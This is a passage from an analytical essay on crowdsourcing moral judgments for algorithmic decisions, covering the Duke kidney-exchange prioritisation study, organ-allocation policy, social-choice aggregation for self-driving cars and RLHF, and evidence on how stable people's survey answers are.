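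In the main comparison, the researchers ran both the standard and the adapted program 20 times. Each matched about 61.7 per cent of all pairs. Both programs find the most transplants possible each day, but their totals could still have differed, because the patients left unmatched one day affect which matches are possible the next. The standard program matched about 62 per cent of every type of patient, while the adapted program matched patient 1 nearly twice as often as patient 8. The adapted program also matched patients 2 and 3 more often than the standard program did, and patients 6 and 7 less often.

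The second experiment divided the pairs by blood type. Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Pairs with such a patient or donor are "underdemanded", or hard to match, unless the patient and donor have the same type. Almost all of the effect was on these pairs. Among the other pairs, both programs matched every type of patient at similarly high rates.

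This makes sense, because a patient who is easy to match seldom has to compete for a place. But it also means the penalty for being a 70-year-old frequent drinker with cancer depends on blood type. Such a patient could lose a transplant because of the scores if he has type O blood, but they hardly matter if he has type AB. Freedman and colleagues don't judge whether this counts for or against using such priorities. A defender could say that the exchange has to break ties somehow, and that most ties occur among hard-to-match patients. Even so, the people who took the survey couldn't have known that their answers would affect patients so unevenly.

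In the third experiment, the researchers kept the order of the scores but changed their sizes. Patient 1 still had a score of 1, patient 3 had 0.999, patient 2 had 0.998, and so on down to 0.993 for patient 8. The program matched almost the same proportion of each type of patient as before. Other scores with the same order also made little difference.

The sizes of the scores can matter in principle. Suppose the program can find kidneys for either patients 1 and 8 or two people like patient 3. Using the original scores, it would choose patients 1 and 8, whose total is 1.003 against 0.472. Using the new scores, it would choose the two like patient 3, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare or had little effect overall. Most ties were probably between one patient and another, where only the order of the scores matters.

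The result suggests that the exchange didn't need the Bradley-Terry model. The direct scores ranked the eight patients in the same order as the percentage of times people chose each one, so ranking them by those percentages would have led to almost the same transplants. The model would matter more if an exchange let scores override the number of transplants, but these scores are least suitable for that use.

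### How far can the scores be trusted?

Freedman and colleagues give several reasons for not using their scores in a real exchange. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the general population, although those in both surveys varied widely in age, politics and education. The workers also had no expert advice, for example on the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers think a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, but they say the best mix isn't obvious, since medical training doesn't help much in deciding whether it matters that a patient has young children.

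The participants also worked fast. They took seven minutes on average to complete the main survey, or about 15 seconds per choice if they spent no time on the instructions. The quickest took a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice. This may be enough time to record a first reaction, but it is very little for deciding who gets a kidney.

Both surveys described the waiting list, where patients compete for kidneys from a common supply. In an exchange, each patient brings a donor whose kidney goes to someone else. Some people might think that bringing a donor gives every patient an equal claim, whatever their own views on drinking. The study can't show whether people think this, because nobody told the participants that the patients had brought donors.

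Two values for each attribute are also too few. The program has no score for a 50-year-old or for someone who has two drinks a day. The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* quotes John Dickerson, one of the researchers, wondering how many hamburgers and beers would make a lifestyle bad enough to count against a patient. He hoped a method like this could help find where to draw the line. That would require many more values, and the number of pairs to judge grows quickly as values are added. With five values for each of the three attributes, there would be 125 possible patients and 7,750 pairs. No one could judge them all, so the researchers would have to ask about a sample and rely on the attribute-based model to predict the other judgments.

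*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) makes the same point about the burden of comparing every pair. It also warns that people with a stake in organ policy may not report their real ethical priorities. For instance, a surgeon whose patients are mostly old might play down the importance of age. The Mechanical Turk workers had almost nothing to gain by lying. Replacing them with patients and surgeons, as Freedman and colleagues recommend, would bring in people who know and care more about the decision but also have more reason to slant their answers.

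Freedman and colleagues conclude that there are "no fundamental technical obstacles" to building such a system. Their study supports this for a program that breaks ties between a few types of patient. They also expect their main finding, that priorities mostly affect hard-to-match pairs, to hold for other scores and in real exchanges. This is plausible because the finding depends on blood types, but they tested it only in simulation.

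### Is the method a hybrid?

Freedman and colleagues call their method a hybrid because its list of attributes is top-down, while its weights come from people's choices between patients. They argue that the method avoids picking a complete moral theory, because ordinary people choose the attributes. The method also makes the program's decisions easier to explain, since they depend on attributes that most people accept as reasons.

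The list of attributes is also meant to reduce prejudice. If the descriptions had mentioned race, the program might have learned to use it, even though most participants thought it shouldn't count. Leaving race out prevents this, but Freedman and colleagues admit that subtler bias could remain. For example, if frequent drinking were more common in one ethnic group than in another, the program would give that group fewer kidneys even without information about ethnicity.

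The most important top-down element is the rule that more transplants always come first, which isn't on the list of attributes and overrides every preference in the survey. An exchange that only maximises the total weight of its transplants doesn't follow this rule. The researchers adopted this substantial moral principle without asking the participants about it, though many people would probably agree with it.

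The learning is modest, however. Participants judged every possible pair, so the program never has to score a kind of patient they hadn't seen. The direct scores only summarise their answers. The attribute-based model could make predictions, but the researchers don't report testing it by hiding some of the 28 pairs and checking whether it predicted people's choices. The reordered scores are close to the direct ones, which suggests that it would have done well. The study also doesn't test Freedman's earlier claim, in her thesis, that the method could be "easily generalized to other domains".

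### Should people judge decisions or results?

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people which patient to prioritise confuses means with ends, and they name the kidney study as one that does this. They think people should say what they want a transplant system to achieve, and a computer should work out which decisions will achieve it. The distinction comes from a 2015 paper on kidney exchange that Dickerson wrote with Tuomas Sandholm, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

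Suppose an easily matched 30-year-old and a hard-to-match 50-year-old are competing for a kidney. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible might choose the younger patient because she will probably live longer. But she may well get another offer next week, while he may never get one, so choosing him could save both. Simulating the exchange can show whether it would, which a person can't tell from the two descriptions alone.

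Zilberstein and colleagues tried their alternative on heart transplants. Each participant answered about 40 questions comparing hypothetical outcomes for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants, and equity. The researchers assumed that a person's overall judgment was a weighted sum of these outcomes, estimated the weights, and searched for the policy with the highest total. Measured by the combined weights, the current American policy achieved 66 per cent of what was possible with perfect hindsight, and the new one 95 per cent. The new policy had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had designed it to do well by the same weights.

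The criticism is strong when people care about a patient's age or health only because it affects survival, but weaker when they care about the reason for a decision. Someone may think it unfair to put a patient last because he used to drink, even if doing so would save more years of life. Total deaths and survival rates don't reflect that objection, which is about how the system treats him. The Duke project began from the view that consequences aren't all that matters, so it had a reason to ask about individual patients.

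Researchers could also combine the two kinds of question. Freedman and colleagues had already simulated the effects of their scores. They could have shown participants that the program would match patient 1 nearly twice as often as patient 8, and that almost all of the loss would fall on hard-to-match patients, and then asked whether they still wanted the program.

### Has anyone used the method?

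Dickerson told The Outline that he didn't think any of the Duke researchers wanted to leave organ allocation entirely to crowdsourcing. He had helped write the software for the UNOS exchange, where an expert committee set the weights. Zilberstein and colleagues still describe this kind of online survey as something researchers have studied for kidney exchange, and they don't mention an exchange that has adopted it.

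The survey answers have been useful to other researchers, however. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses the Duke team's data to model differences between people's preferences, instead of giving everyone the same set of scores. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the 28 choices to language models and compared the results with those of the 289 people. All the models matched people on the two best and two worst patients. But many put light drinking ahead of youth, while people tended to do the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even over a 70-year-old who was better in both other ways. A hospital couldn't have used these models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a substitute for asking people, though newer ones may behave differently.

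### How does American organ policy gather values?

American policymakers ask people about their values, mainly for allocating kidneys from donors who have died. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, has been planning to replace its fixed classes of kidney patients with a single score for each patient. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes how OPTN's kidney committee worked on the score. In 2021 the committee asked the transplant community to rank priorities and consulted focus groups of patients. It used the answers to set some initial weights for the score and had analysts simulate the effects. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then helped it look for weights that would best meet its goals.

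This resembles the kidney study in its general steps, from people's values to weights to simulation. But committee members make the moral decisions between the steps, and they also choose goals for the system's results, as Zilberstein and colleagues recommend. Zilberstein and colleagues say the weights for such scores currently come from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes instead of patients. For example, a participant might say how much more important medical urgency is than distance from the donor's hospital.

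Temple lists ten attributes that the committee has chosen for kidneys, including medical urgency, waiting time, distance, being a child, and having donated an organ in the past. Drinking and skin cancer aren't among them. One of the committee's goals is that patients should not lose access because of their blood type, especially if they have type O or B, so it would want to look closely at a tie-breaking rule that mostly affects patients with hard-to-match blood types.

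The plan was still unfinished when the committee asked for public comments in early 2025. One response in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) questioned whether small differences between patients' scores are meaningful. The Duke simulations give some support to that concern, because gaps of 0.001 between scores changed patients' chances almost as much as the original gaps had. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) say in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the analytical tools behind such policies had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

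At its April 2026 meeting, the network's board discussed more practical problems, such as how to define an organ offer and which kidneys need a faster route to a patient, according to OPTN (2026). OPTN also reports that the group working on the faster route planned to survey the organizations that recover organs from donors. The public can comment on formal proposals. The sponsoring committee reviews every comment, and the board considers them before it votes, according to The Alliance, an organ donation group.

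Such consultation doesn't always decide the outcome. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that in November 2025 the network had advanced a decision affecting lung patients without clear public communication or patient involvement, and against the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee. The United States already uses a combined score for lungs, so even a score based partly on people's values can change later without their agreement.

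## Whose judgments should count when people disagree?

The kidney study's scores imply that about 40 per cent of people would give a kidney to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks rather than to a healthy 30-year-old who has five drinks a day. The adapted program picks the 30-year-old, as the other 60 per cent would, every time it chooses between just those two patients. The Bradley-Terry model combined everyone's answers into one set of scores, and the minority had no further influence on that choice.

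The framework paper lists other ways to deal with disagreement. For example, some people consider it wrong to lie to protect a family member, while others consider it a duty. Conitzer and colleagues say a successful moral AI system doesn't have to "dictate one true answer" in such cases. Once researchers know how much different people value each factor, they could give the machine the values of one person or group, let models of many people's values vote on each decision, or use only the values that everyone shares.

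### What does each option assume?

The framework paper calls the use of one person's or group's values a type of moral relativism, the view that what is right depends on whose standards apply. This option suits a program that acts for one person on matters that mainly concern her, such as dividing her charitable donations. It is harder to defend for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian may not share the owner's values. A designer could also choose a group because she thinks its members are right about morality, but she needs a reason to think so.

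Using only shared values leaves the machine without an answer in the case of the lie, though this approach seems to assume the least. It also becomes less useful as more people take part. If 99 per cent of a population accepts a rule, a random group of 100 people will accept it unanimously only about 37 per cent of the time. A designer could require 95 per cent agreement instead, but that is a voting rule, and she has to justify that threshold.

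*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) helps to separate two assumptions that voting can rest on. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, each opinion is evidence about a fact. If one wants to go skiing and the other snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, and they need a fair compromise. Robinson argues that even if there are moral facts, it isn't obvious whether a moral disagreement should be treated like the first case or the second.

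A machine may decide differently depending on whether it seeks a compromise between people's opinions or treats them as evidence. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think an act is permissible and mildly good, worth 5, while 20 think it is a grave wrong, worth −100. A machine seeking a compromise could hold a vote and perform the act. A machine that treated the opinions as evidence might assign a 20 per cent probability to the act being gravely wrong. The act's expected moral value would then be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16, and the machine would refrain. This second method takes minority warnings seriously, but it also gives great power to anyone who calls everything a grave wrong.

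### Do individual mistakes wash out?

Conitzer and colleagues hope that idiosyncratic mistakes will be "washed out in the aggregate." In doing so, they treat moral opinions as evidence of moral truth, since a mistaken judgment has to be wrong about something. If there is no moral truth, a mistake could only mean something like a judgment that the person would withdraw after more thought.

Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big crowd of competent judges, but shared ones don't. Suppose a shared blind spot leads everyone to the wrong answer in 20 per cent of cases, and each person is right 87.5 per cent of the time in the remaining cases, or 70 per cent overall. The majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote. Someone without the blind spot could do better than the majority, but the others would outvote her whenever the blind spot misled them.

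The kidney study's survey described a waiting list rather than an exchange, which may have caused a shared error. If the description misled people, it probably pushed many of them in the same direction, and recruiting more participants wouldn't have corrected it. Researchers couldn't detect this from the answers alone, because a shared mistake would look like a consensus.

Robinson has a more basic doubt about whether voting is reliable. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote would produce a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics. This comparison may be too pessimistic for everyday cases, since people have much more practice judging promises and insults than quantum mechanics. It is more convincing for unfamiliar problems, which are often where designers most want help.

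The framework paper says only that *idiosyncratic* mistakes cancel out. Some of Conitzer's later work makes a similar assumption. His lecture slides, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, describe a 2019 model with Hanrui Zhang in which there is one correct rule and each person has a noisy version of it. The question is how many people a researcher must survey, and how many questions each person must answer, to learn the correct rule. The model can help researchers decide how large a survey should be, but only if people's errors really are noise.

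### How much gasoline is as bad as a bag of trash?

Conitzer had been working with other colleagues at Duke on a simpler kind of disagreement. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, ask how many gallons of gasoline are as bad for society as one bag of landfill trash. They doubt that science alone can answer this, because the harms are of different kinds. An agreed number could help a government decide when to replace an old car, for instance, since building a new one also does damage. In a 2017 abstract for *The IV AMMCS International Conference*, Conitzer presented this work as a response to disagreement among the people whose moral judgments a machine learns from.

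When a group has to choose a single number, taking the median of people's answers is attractive because nobody can gain by lying, as long as each person prefers results closer to her true answer. If three people answer 2, 4 and 10 gallons, the median is 4 and the average is about 5.3. If the third person exaggerates and says 1,000, the average rises to about 335 but the median is still 4.

The method breaks down when a third harm is added, such as clearing a small plot of forest. Each person now gives three ratios:

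| | Gallons as bad as one plot | Bags as bad as one gallon | Bags as bad as one plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each person's ratios are consistent, because the first times the second equals the third, but the medians are not. By the medians, a plot is as bad as one gallon and a gallon is as bad as one bag, yet a plot is as bad as two bags. A government using these numbers would accept clearing a plot to save 1.25 gallons, and then burning those 1.25 gallons to save 1.5 bags. It would then have cleared a plot to save 1.5 bags, which is a bad exchange by the third median.

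### A rule that keeps the ratios consistent

In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) look for consistent ratios that stay as close as possible to people's answers. The simplest rule picks the ratios with the smallest total difference from everyone's answers. However, this gives too much weight to ratios that happen to involve large numbers. In one of the team's examples, the rule makes a gallon of gasoline as bad as 1.5 bags of trash when people measure forest in square metres, but as bad as 2 bags when they use square centimetres, even though nobody has changed their mind.

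The authors therefore measure differences between logarithms. Let *t(a,b)* be the chosen number of units of *b* that are as bad as one unit of *a*, and let *tᵢ(a,b)* be person *i*'s answer. The rule picks the consistent ratios that

minimise Σ |ln *t(a,b)* − ln *tᵢ(a,b)*|

where the sum covers every person and every pair of harms. Moving from 1 to 2 now counts as much as moving from 1,000 to 2,000, because both are a doubling.

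With two harms, the rule picks the median. With more, its result doesn't depend on the units, or on whether people compare gasoline with trash or trash with gasoline. It is provably the only distance-based rule that picks the median for two harms and whose result doesn't depend on the units, in a slightly strengthened sense. A computer can also find the result efficiently. Taking logarithms turns the condition that two ratios must multiply to give the third into addition, and the task becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

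The rule doesn't always give a single answer, though. In the table above, the inconsistent medians differ from people's answers by three doublings in total. Consistent ratios differ by at least four, and each person's own set achieves this minimum, as do many mixtures of those sets. So whoever breaks the tie decides whether clearing a plot is as bad as one bag of trash or two.

Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues also offer a statistical defence. If there are correct ratios, and people's answers vary around them in a particular way, the rule picks the ratios that make the answers most probable. This defence assumes that people's errors are independent, so here too the rule would not correct a shared bias. It also fits awkwardly with the doubt, expressed in the 2015 paper, that a correct number exists. The argument from consistency and units is better because it works even if the ratios are only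 a compromise.

Whoever writes the questions also affects how much influence each person has, because splitting a question into parts can change the result even when everyone's judgments stay the same. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman split the harm of gasoline into one unit of global warming and one of energy dependence. One person thinks these are as bad as 2 bags and 1 bag of trash, the second says 1 and 2, and the third says 1 and 1. The median for each part is 1, so gasoline comes to 2 bags. But the first two people both think gasoline as a whole is as bad as 3 bags, so the median would have been 3 if the researchers had asked about it directly.

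The team tested its algorithms on computer-generated votes. Using the rule for morality in general would raise another problem, because every vote must be a positive number. Someone who thinks that no number of broken promises could be as bad as one murder could not express that view as a vote.

### Letting models of voters decide for cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built the kind of system that the framework paper had suggested, in which models of people vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* quotes the suggestion and applies it to self-driving cars. Their data were 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash.

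The system learns a set of weights for each visitor, showing how much she cares about features such as the number, age and species of the potential victims. It then combines these into one summary model. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how the visitors would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. This method can handle many more kinds of case than the kidney study, including ones that nobody has judged.

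Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule doesn't matter in their system. That choice is usually contentious because different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. In the summary model, an option's appeal varies from voter to voter in a bell curve around a central value. Under all the common voting rules, the option with the highest central value wins or ties for first place. Under some of these rules, removing a losing option also never changes the winner.

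But the voting rules agree partly because the summary model has already removed the disagreements that would make them produce different results. Majority votes among real people can go round in a circle, as with the kidney patients Ann, Ben and Cal, and the summary model can't represent such a circle. It turns a society with several distinct moral views into a single view with some variation around it.

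The summary can also overrule a majority. Feffer and colleagues, whose criticism is discussed below, describe it as a simple average of the voters' weights. Suppose 60 voters prefer swerving by 1 point on the model's scale, and 40 prefer going straight by 3 points. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the car goes straight. On this scale, a voter who prefers swerving by 1 point would choose it about 84 per cent of the time, and a voter who prefers going straight by 3 points would choose it about 99.9 per cent of the time. The system therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, who may have stronger convictions or may just find hard questions easier to answer.

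### Can minorities lose every dispute?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects a minority. They imagine two groups, each with one set of weights that all its members share, and scale both sets to the same size so that neither group counts for more by being more consistent. If we picture each set of weights as an arrow, the groups always agree when the arrows point the same way, disagree about half of all cases when the arrows are at a right angle, and disagree about every case when the arrows point in opposite directions. The car follows the average of the two arrows, weighted by group size.

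Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, their formulas give these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So the minority loses most heavily when it disagrees most, which is when it most needs protection.

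The majority can do even better by lying. If the arrows are at a right angle, it can report an arrow tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority truly wants, and the minority has no influence on the result. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets its preferred direction in every Nash equilibrium in which each group settles on one report. When the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, no such equilibrium exists, because at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

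A defender can say that visitors to Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since the website was originally built to study how people judge crashes. Visitors also chose between pictures instead of reporting weights directly, and most didn't know the average, so strategic voting is unlikely to have distorted those data. The danger would be greater if real cars used the results, because car makers and campaigners would have a motive to shift the average and the means to study it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the voting system, reports that very few rules prevent manipulation if people may hold any preferences at all.

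The comparison with a minority's share of the population is also open to challenge. In an ordinary majority vote between these two groups, the minority would lose every dispute, so honest averaging treats it better than a familiar democratic method does. Taking the median of each weight doesn't help the minority either, because the majority then always wins. Feffer and colleagues point out that picking one person at random and following that person's values would give a 30 per cent minority 30 per cent of the decisions, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But they also report the standard objection that this leaves too much to chance, and few passengers would want their car to follow a random stranger's values.

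Proportional influence isn't always fair either. If 70 per cent of people wanted cars to endanger the other 30 per cent, the minority would still be in danger even if it won a third of the disputes. Rights protect people against this better than a different way of averaging judgments would. Noothigattu and colleagues leave some room for rights, because their car uses a vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. That leaves much of the moral decision making to legislators, including the choice of which rights to protect.

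### Who chooses the voters and the rule?

Seth Baum (2020) argues that social choice gives AI ethics only a weak foundation, because society has no single aggregate view to measure. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Each decision affects the result, so designers can't avoid moral choices by deferring to society.

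Standing is the hardest of the three for the car system. Its voters were visitors to a website, but the possible victims included dogs and very young children, who can't vote. A designer could ask adults to consider their interests, as Moral Machine in effect did, but somebody had to decide that before the voting began. The framework paper mentions giving the machine the values of "a specific individual or group" without saying how to choose the group.

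Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong raised this problem in a 2017 workshop paper that Conitzer quotes in his lecture. They asked, "Whose preferences should count and what should be the voting rule used?" They also asked how to remove bias, prejudice and confusion from people's judgments. Removing prejudice requires deciding which judgments are prejudiced, and that takes a moral standard that doesn't come from the vote.

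Baum's objection shows that voting doesn't make a machine morally neutral, but not that voting is a bad method. A designer who picked a moral theory instead would also have to choose whose theory to use and how to apply it. A designer who uses a survey can publish the list of participants, run several voting rules on the same answers, and report which decisions change. The choice of rule matters little when a car would brake under every reasonable rule. If the decision depends on whether the participants were Swiss or American, the designer at least knows that it needs further argument.

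In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to change which views a machine will count. In extreme cases, they could alter society itself, for example through fertility policy or genocide. No voting rule can detect this, because the remaining votes would all be genuine. He proposes a mix of ethics and governance, and considers basing AI ethics on something other than social choice.

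Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting, so that people can hear one another's reasons before a program combines their answers. Robinson agrees that discussion may reduce disagreement and leave people better informed, but notes that it won't always produce consensus. The designers would still need a rule for any disagreement that remained.

### From car crashes to chatbots

Conitzer and Rachel Freedman, lead author of the kidney study's paper, returned to the idea with ten co-authors in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which is about training large language models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second program learns from these comparisons to score answers, often using the Bradley-Terry model, and developers then train the language model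 to produce answers with high scores.

The people making the comparisons often disagree, and pooling their choices hides this. If 55 out of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score. A model trained only to maximise the score would be blunt every time, although 45 people preferred the gentle answer. The 2024 paper argues that social choice theory can help developers decide how to combine such conflicting judgments, or conflicting views about the written principles some developers use in training.

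Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik likewise observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that work on aligning AI with human values tends to combine people's views, often only implicitly. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons have therefore chosen a way to settle disagreements, even if they don't think of it as a vote.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than a thousand people around the world how its models should behave, and had compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. It changed the document in some of the places where the two differed. This gave the public some influence over a widely used product, but the company decided whom to ask and which disagreements should lead to a change. The process was closer to a consultation than to the framework paper's proposal, in which models of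 people's values would vote on the decision itself.

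## Do survey answers show what people value?

The 289 people in the kidney study judged each pair of patients once, and the team built its scores on those answers. This works only if they would have answered similarly on another day or with different wording or options. Conitzer and colleagues raised part of this problem in the framework paper, and members of the team have since tested it, mostly with new kidney surveys.

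### Should a moral machine copy framing effects?

People's choices can depend on how someone describes a problem, even when the facts are the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. For example, more patients might accept an operation if the doctor says that 90 per cent survive it than if she says that 10 per cent die. Conitzer and colleagues are sure that framing also affects people's choices in moral dilemmas.

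A machine meant to predict people's judgments has to copy framing effects, because people answer the two descriptions differently, but one meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid them. The framework paper doesn't choose between these aims, but training a program on people's answers suits prediction much better.

Describing cases by their features doesn't solve the problem. A program can give coherent verdicts and still have learned the effect of the wording people read, just as it can learn the effect of the order of questions. Somebody has to decide which wording brings out people's real values, because the answers alone can't show this.

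Other opinions can also sway people. In 2020 Lok Chan and colleagues, including the three leaders of the Duke team, published a study of how supposed AI assessments influence moral decisions about kidneys. Participants' answers varied with the nature and source of the feedback they got, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). This complicates the project's hope that people would catch their mistakes by comparing their own verdicts with a program's. Someone who changes her mind after seeing the program's verdict may have noticed a fact she had overlooked, or she may just have deferred to the program.

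### The same question on ten days

Boerstler and colleagues tested stability by repeatedly asking people the same kidney questions. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

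Three of the six pairs were easy, and more than 99 per cent of the answers to each favoured the same patient. The other three divided people:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Chose A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | gains 25 years, 2 dependents, waited 5 years, normal weight | gains 20 years, 1 dependent, waited 7 years, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second pair | gains 10 years, 1 dependent, waited 5 years, underweight | gains 20 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
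| Third pair | gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 7 years, normal weight | gains 10 years, 2 dependents, waited 3 years, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The dependents were elderly relatives, and the descriptions also gave the hours a week each patient could work after the transplant. Stability is the percentage of the time that a person chose the patient she usually chose, so it can't be lower than 50 per cent. It was at least 99 per cent on the easy pairs. Someone with a stability of 86 per cent will contradict herself about 24 per cent of the time if we ask her twice. Some people always gave the same answer to a hard pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

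The smaller study had 19 people in its analysis and used different features, such as drinking and past crimes. Only one of its pairs really divided people, and average stability on that pair was 89.7 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

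Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the second pair in the table, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one easy pair differed in all five features.

A better explanation is that people change their answers when the choice is close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers also used the repeated answers to estimate the weights. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the best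 estimate of her weights will tend to give them similar scores. The researchers say they have no causal evidence for any of these explanations.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in people's overall way of deciding. For each person, they trained a separate program on each day's answers and compared the programs' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Programs trained on the same person's answers from different days agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 73.4 per cent for programs trained on different people's answers. The researchers find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

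But this comparison isn't fair, because each one-day program learned from about 60 answers, while the programs for different people learned from all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. The one-day programs therefore contain more random error, which makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers also used a better benchmark, an invented participant who always followed one fixed rule. They trained one-day programs on its answers to the same questions, and those programs agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs. The nine-point difference between the invented participant and real people suggests that real people did change from day to day, although a steady rule more complicated than the invented one would also be harder to learn from 60 answers.

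Boerstler and colleagues conclude that a single survey can be enough when the answers are likely to be clear, or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable, but not for a policy on who gets a kidney. This is reasonable, though their participants were few and mostly American, and had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or patients might be more consistent. It is also possible that people's values are stable and only the way they apply them varies. Someone may always care about both need and benefit but weigh them differently on different days.

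### When people would rather flip a coin

The kidney study also made people choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline. Two groups of about 60 people were shown 15 pairs of patients. One group had to pick a patient from each pair, and the other could also choose to flip a coin.

Many people chose to flip a coin when the survey let them. On one question, the group without that option favoured one patient by 54 votes to 6. In the group with it, 35 of 62 people flipped the coin, and the rest favoured the same patient by 22 to 5. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain such results. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They may have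 thought that one drink a week was a poor reason to deny someone a kidney. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to forced choices can't capture this.

A defender of forced choices could say that undecided people simply pick at random when they have to choose. If so, researchers could recover the forced result by ignoring the coin flips, or by counting each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method worked when McElfresh and colleagues added up the votes for the more popular patient in all 15 pairs:

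| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| No coin available | 83% |
| Coin available, flips ignored | 89% |
| Coin available, each flip split in half | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient in a forced choice. Many people who preferred a coin therefore leaned one way but didn't want that leaning to decide the matter. The researchers' statistical test rejects both ways of recovering the forced result, though it seems to treat every vote as independent, even though each person cast 15. Offering a coin flip changed the margins, but not which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs. The margins matter for estimating scores but not for a simple majority vote.

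People may want a coin for several reasons. The patients may seem almost equal, or both may have such strong claims that it seems wrong to refuse either. Each may be better in one respect, or the person may not want to "play god". McElfresh and colleagues turned some of these reasons into models. Each model gives patient *i* a value *u(i)* and sets a threshold λ. In the closeness model, for instance, a person tends to flip the coin when

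|*u(i)* − *u(j)*| < λ

In another model, the respondent tends to flip a coin when both patients' values are above a threshold λ. In a third, she tends to flip one unless one patient is better than the other by at least λ on every feature.

In a second survey, each person judged 40 pairs. The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and used it to predict the other half. Among the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once, the closeness model predicted best for 29, the model with two strong claims for 22, and a standard choice model for only 5. A small neural network predicted best for 30, but for the typical person it did worse than random guessing, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it.

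This is evidence that people have different reasons for being undecided, but the models' advantage was modest. The model with two strong claims gave the typical person's answers a probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the standard model and 33 per cent for guessing. A model that fits someone's answers also doesn't necessarily describe her reasons. For 11 people, the best model was one in which they flip the coin when the patients are very *different*, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

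What a machine should do depends partly on why a person would flip a coin. If she flips it because the patients seem equal, she may not mind if the machine uses some other tie-breaker. If she flips it because both have a strong claim, she may want a lottery that gives each an equal chance. If she doesn't want the responsibility, she may prefer that a doctor decide. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients always care about the outcome, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

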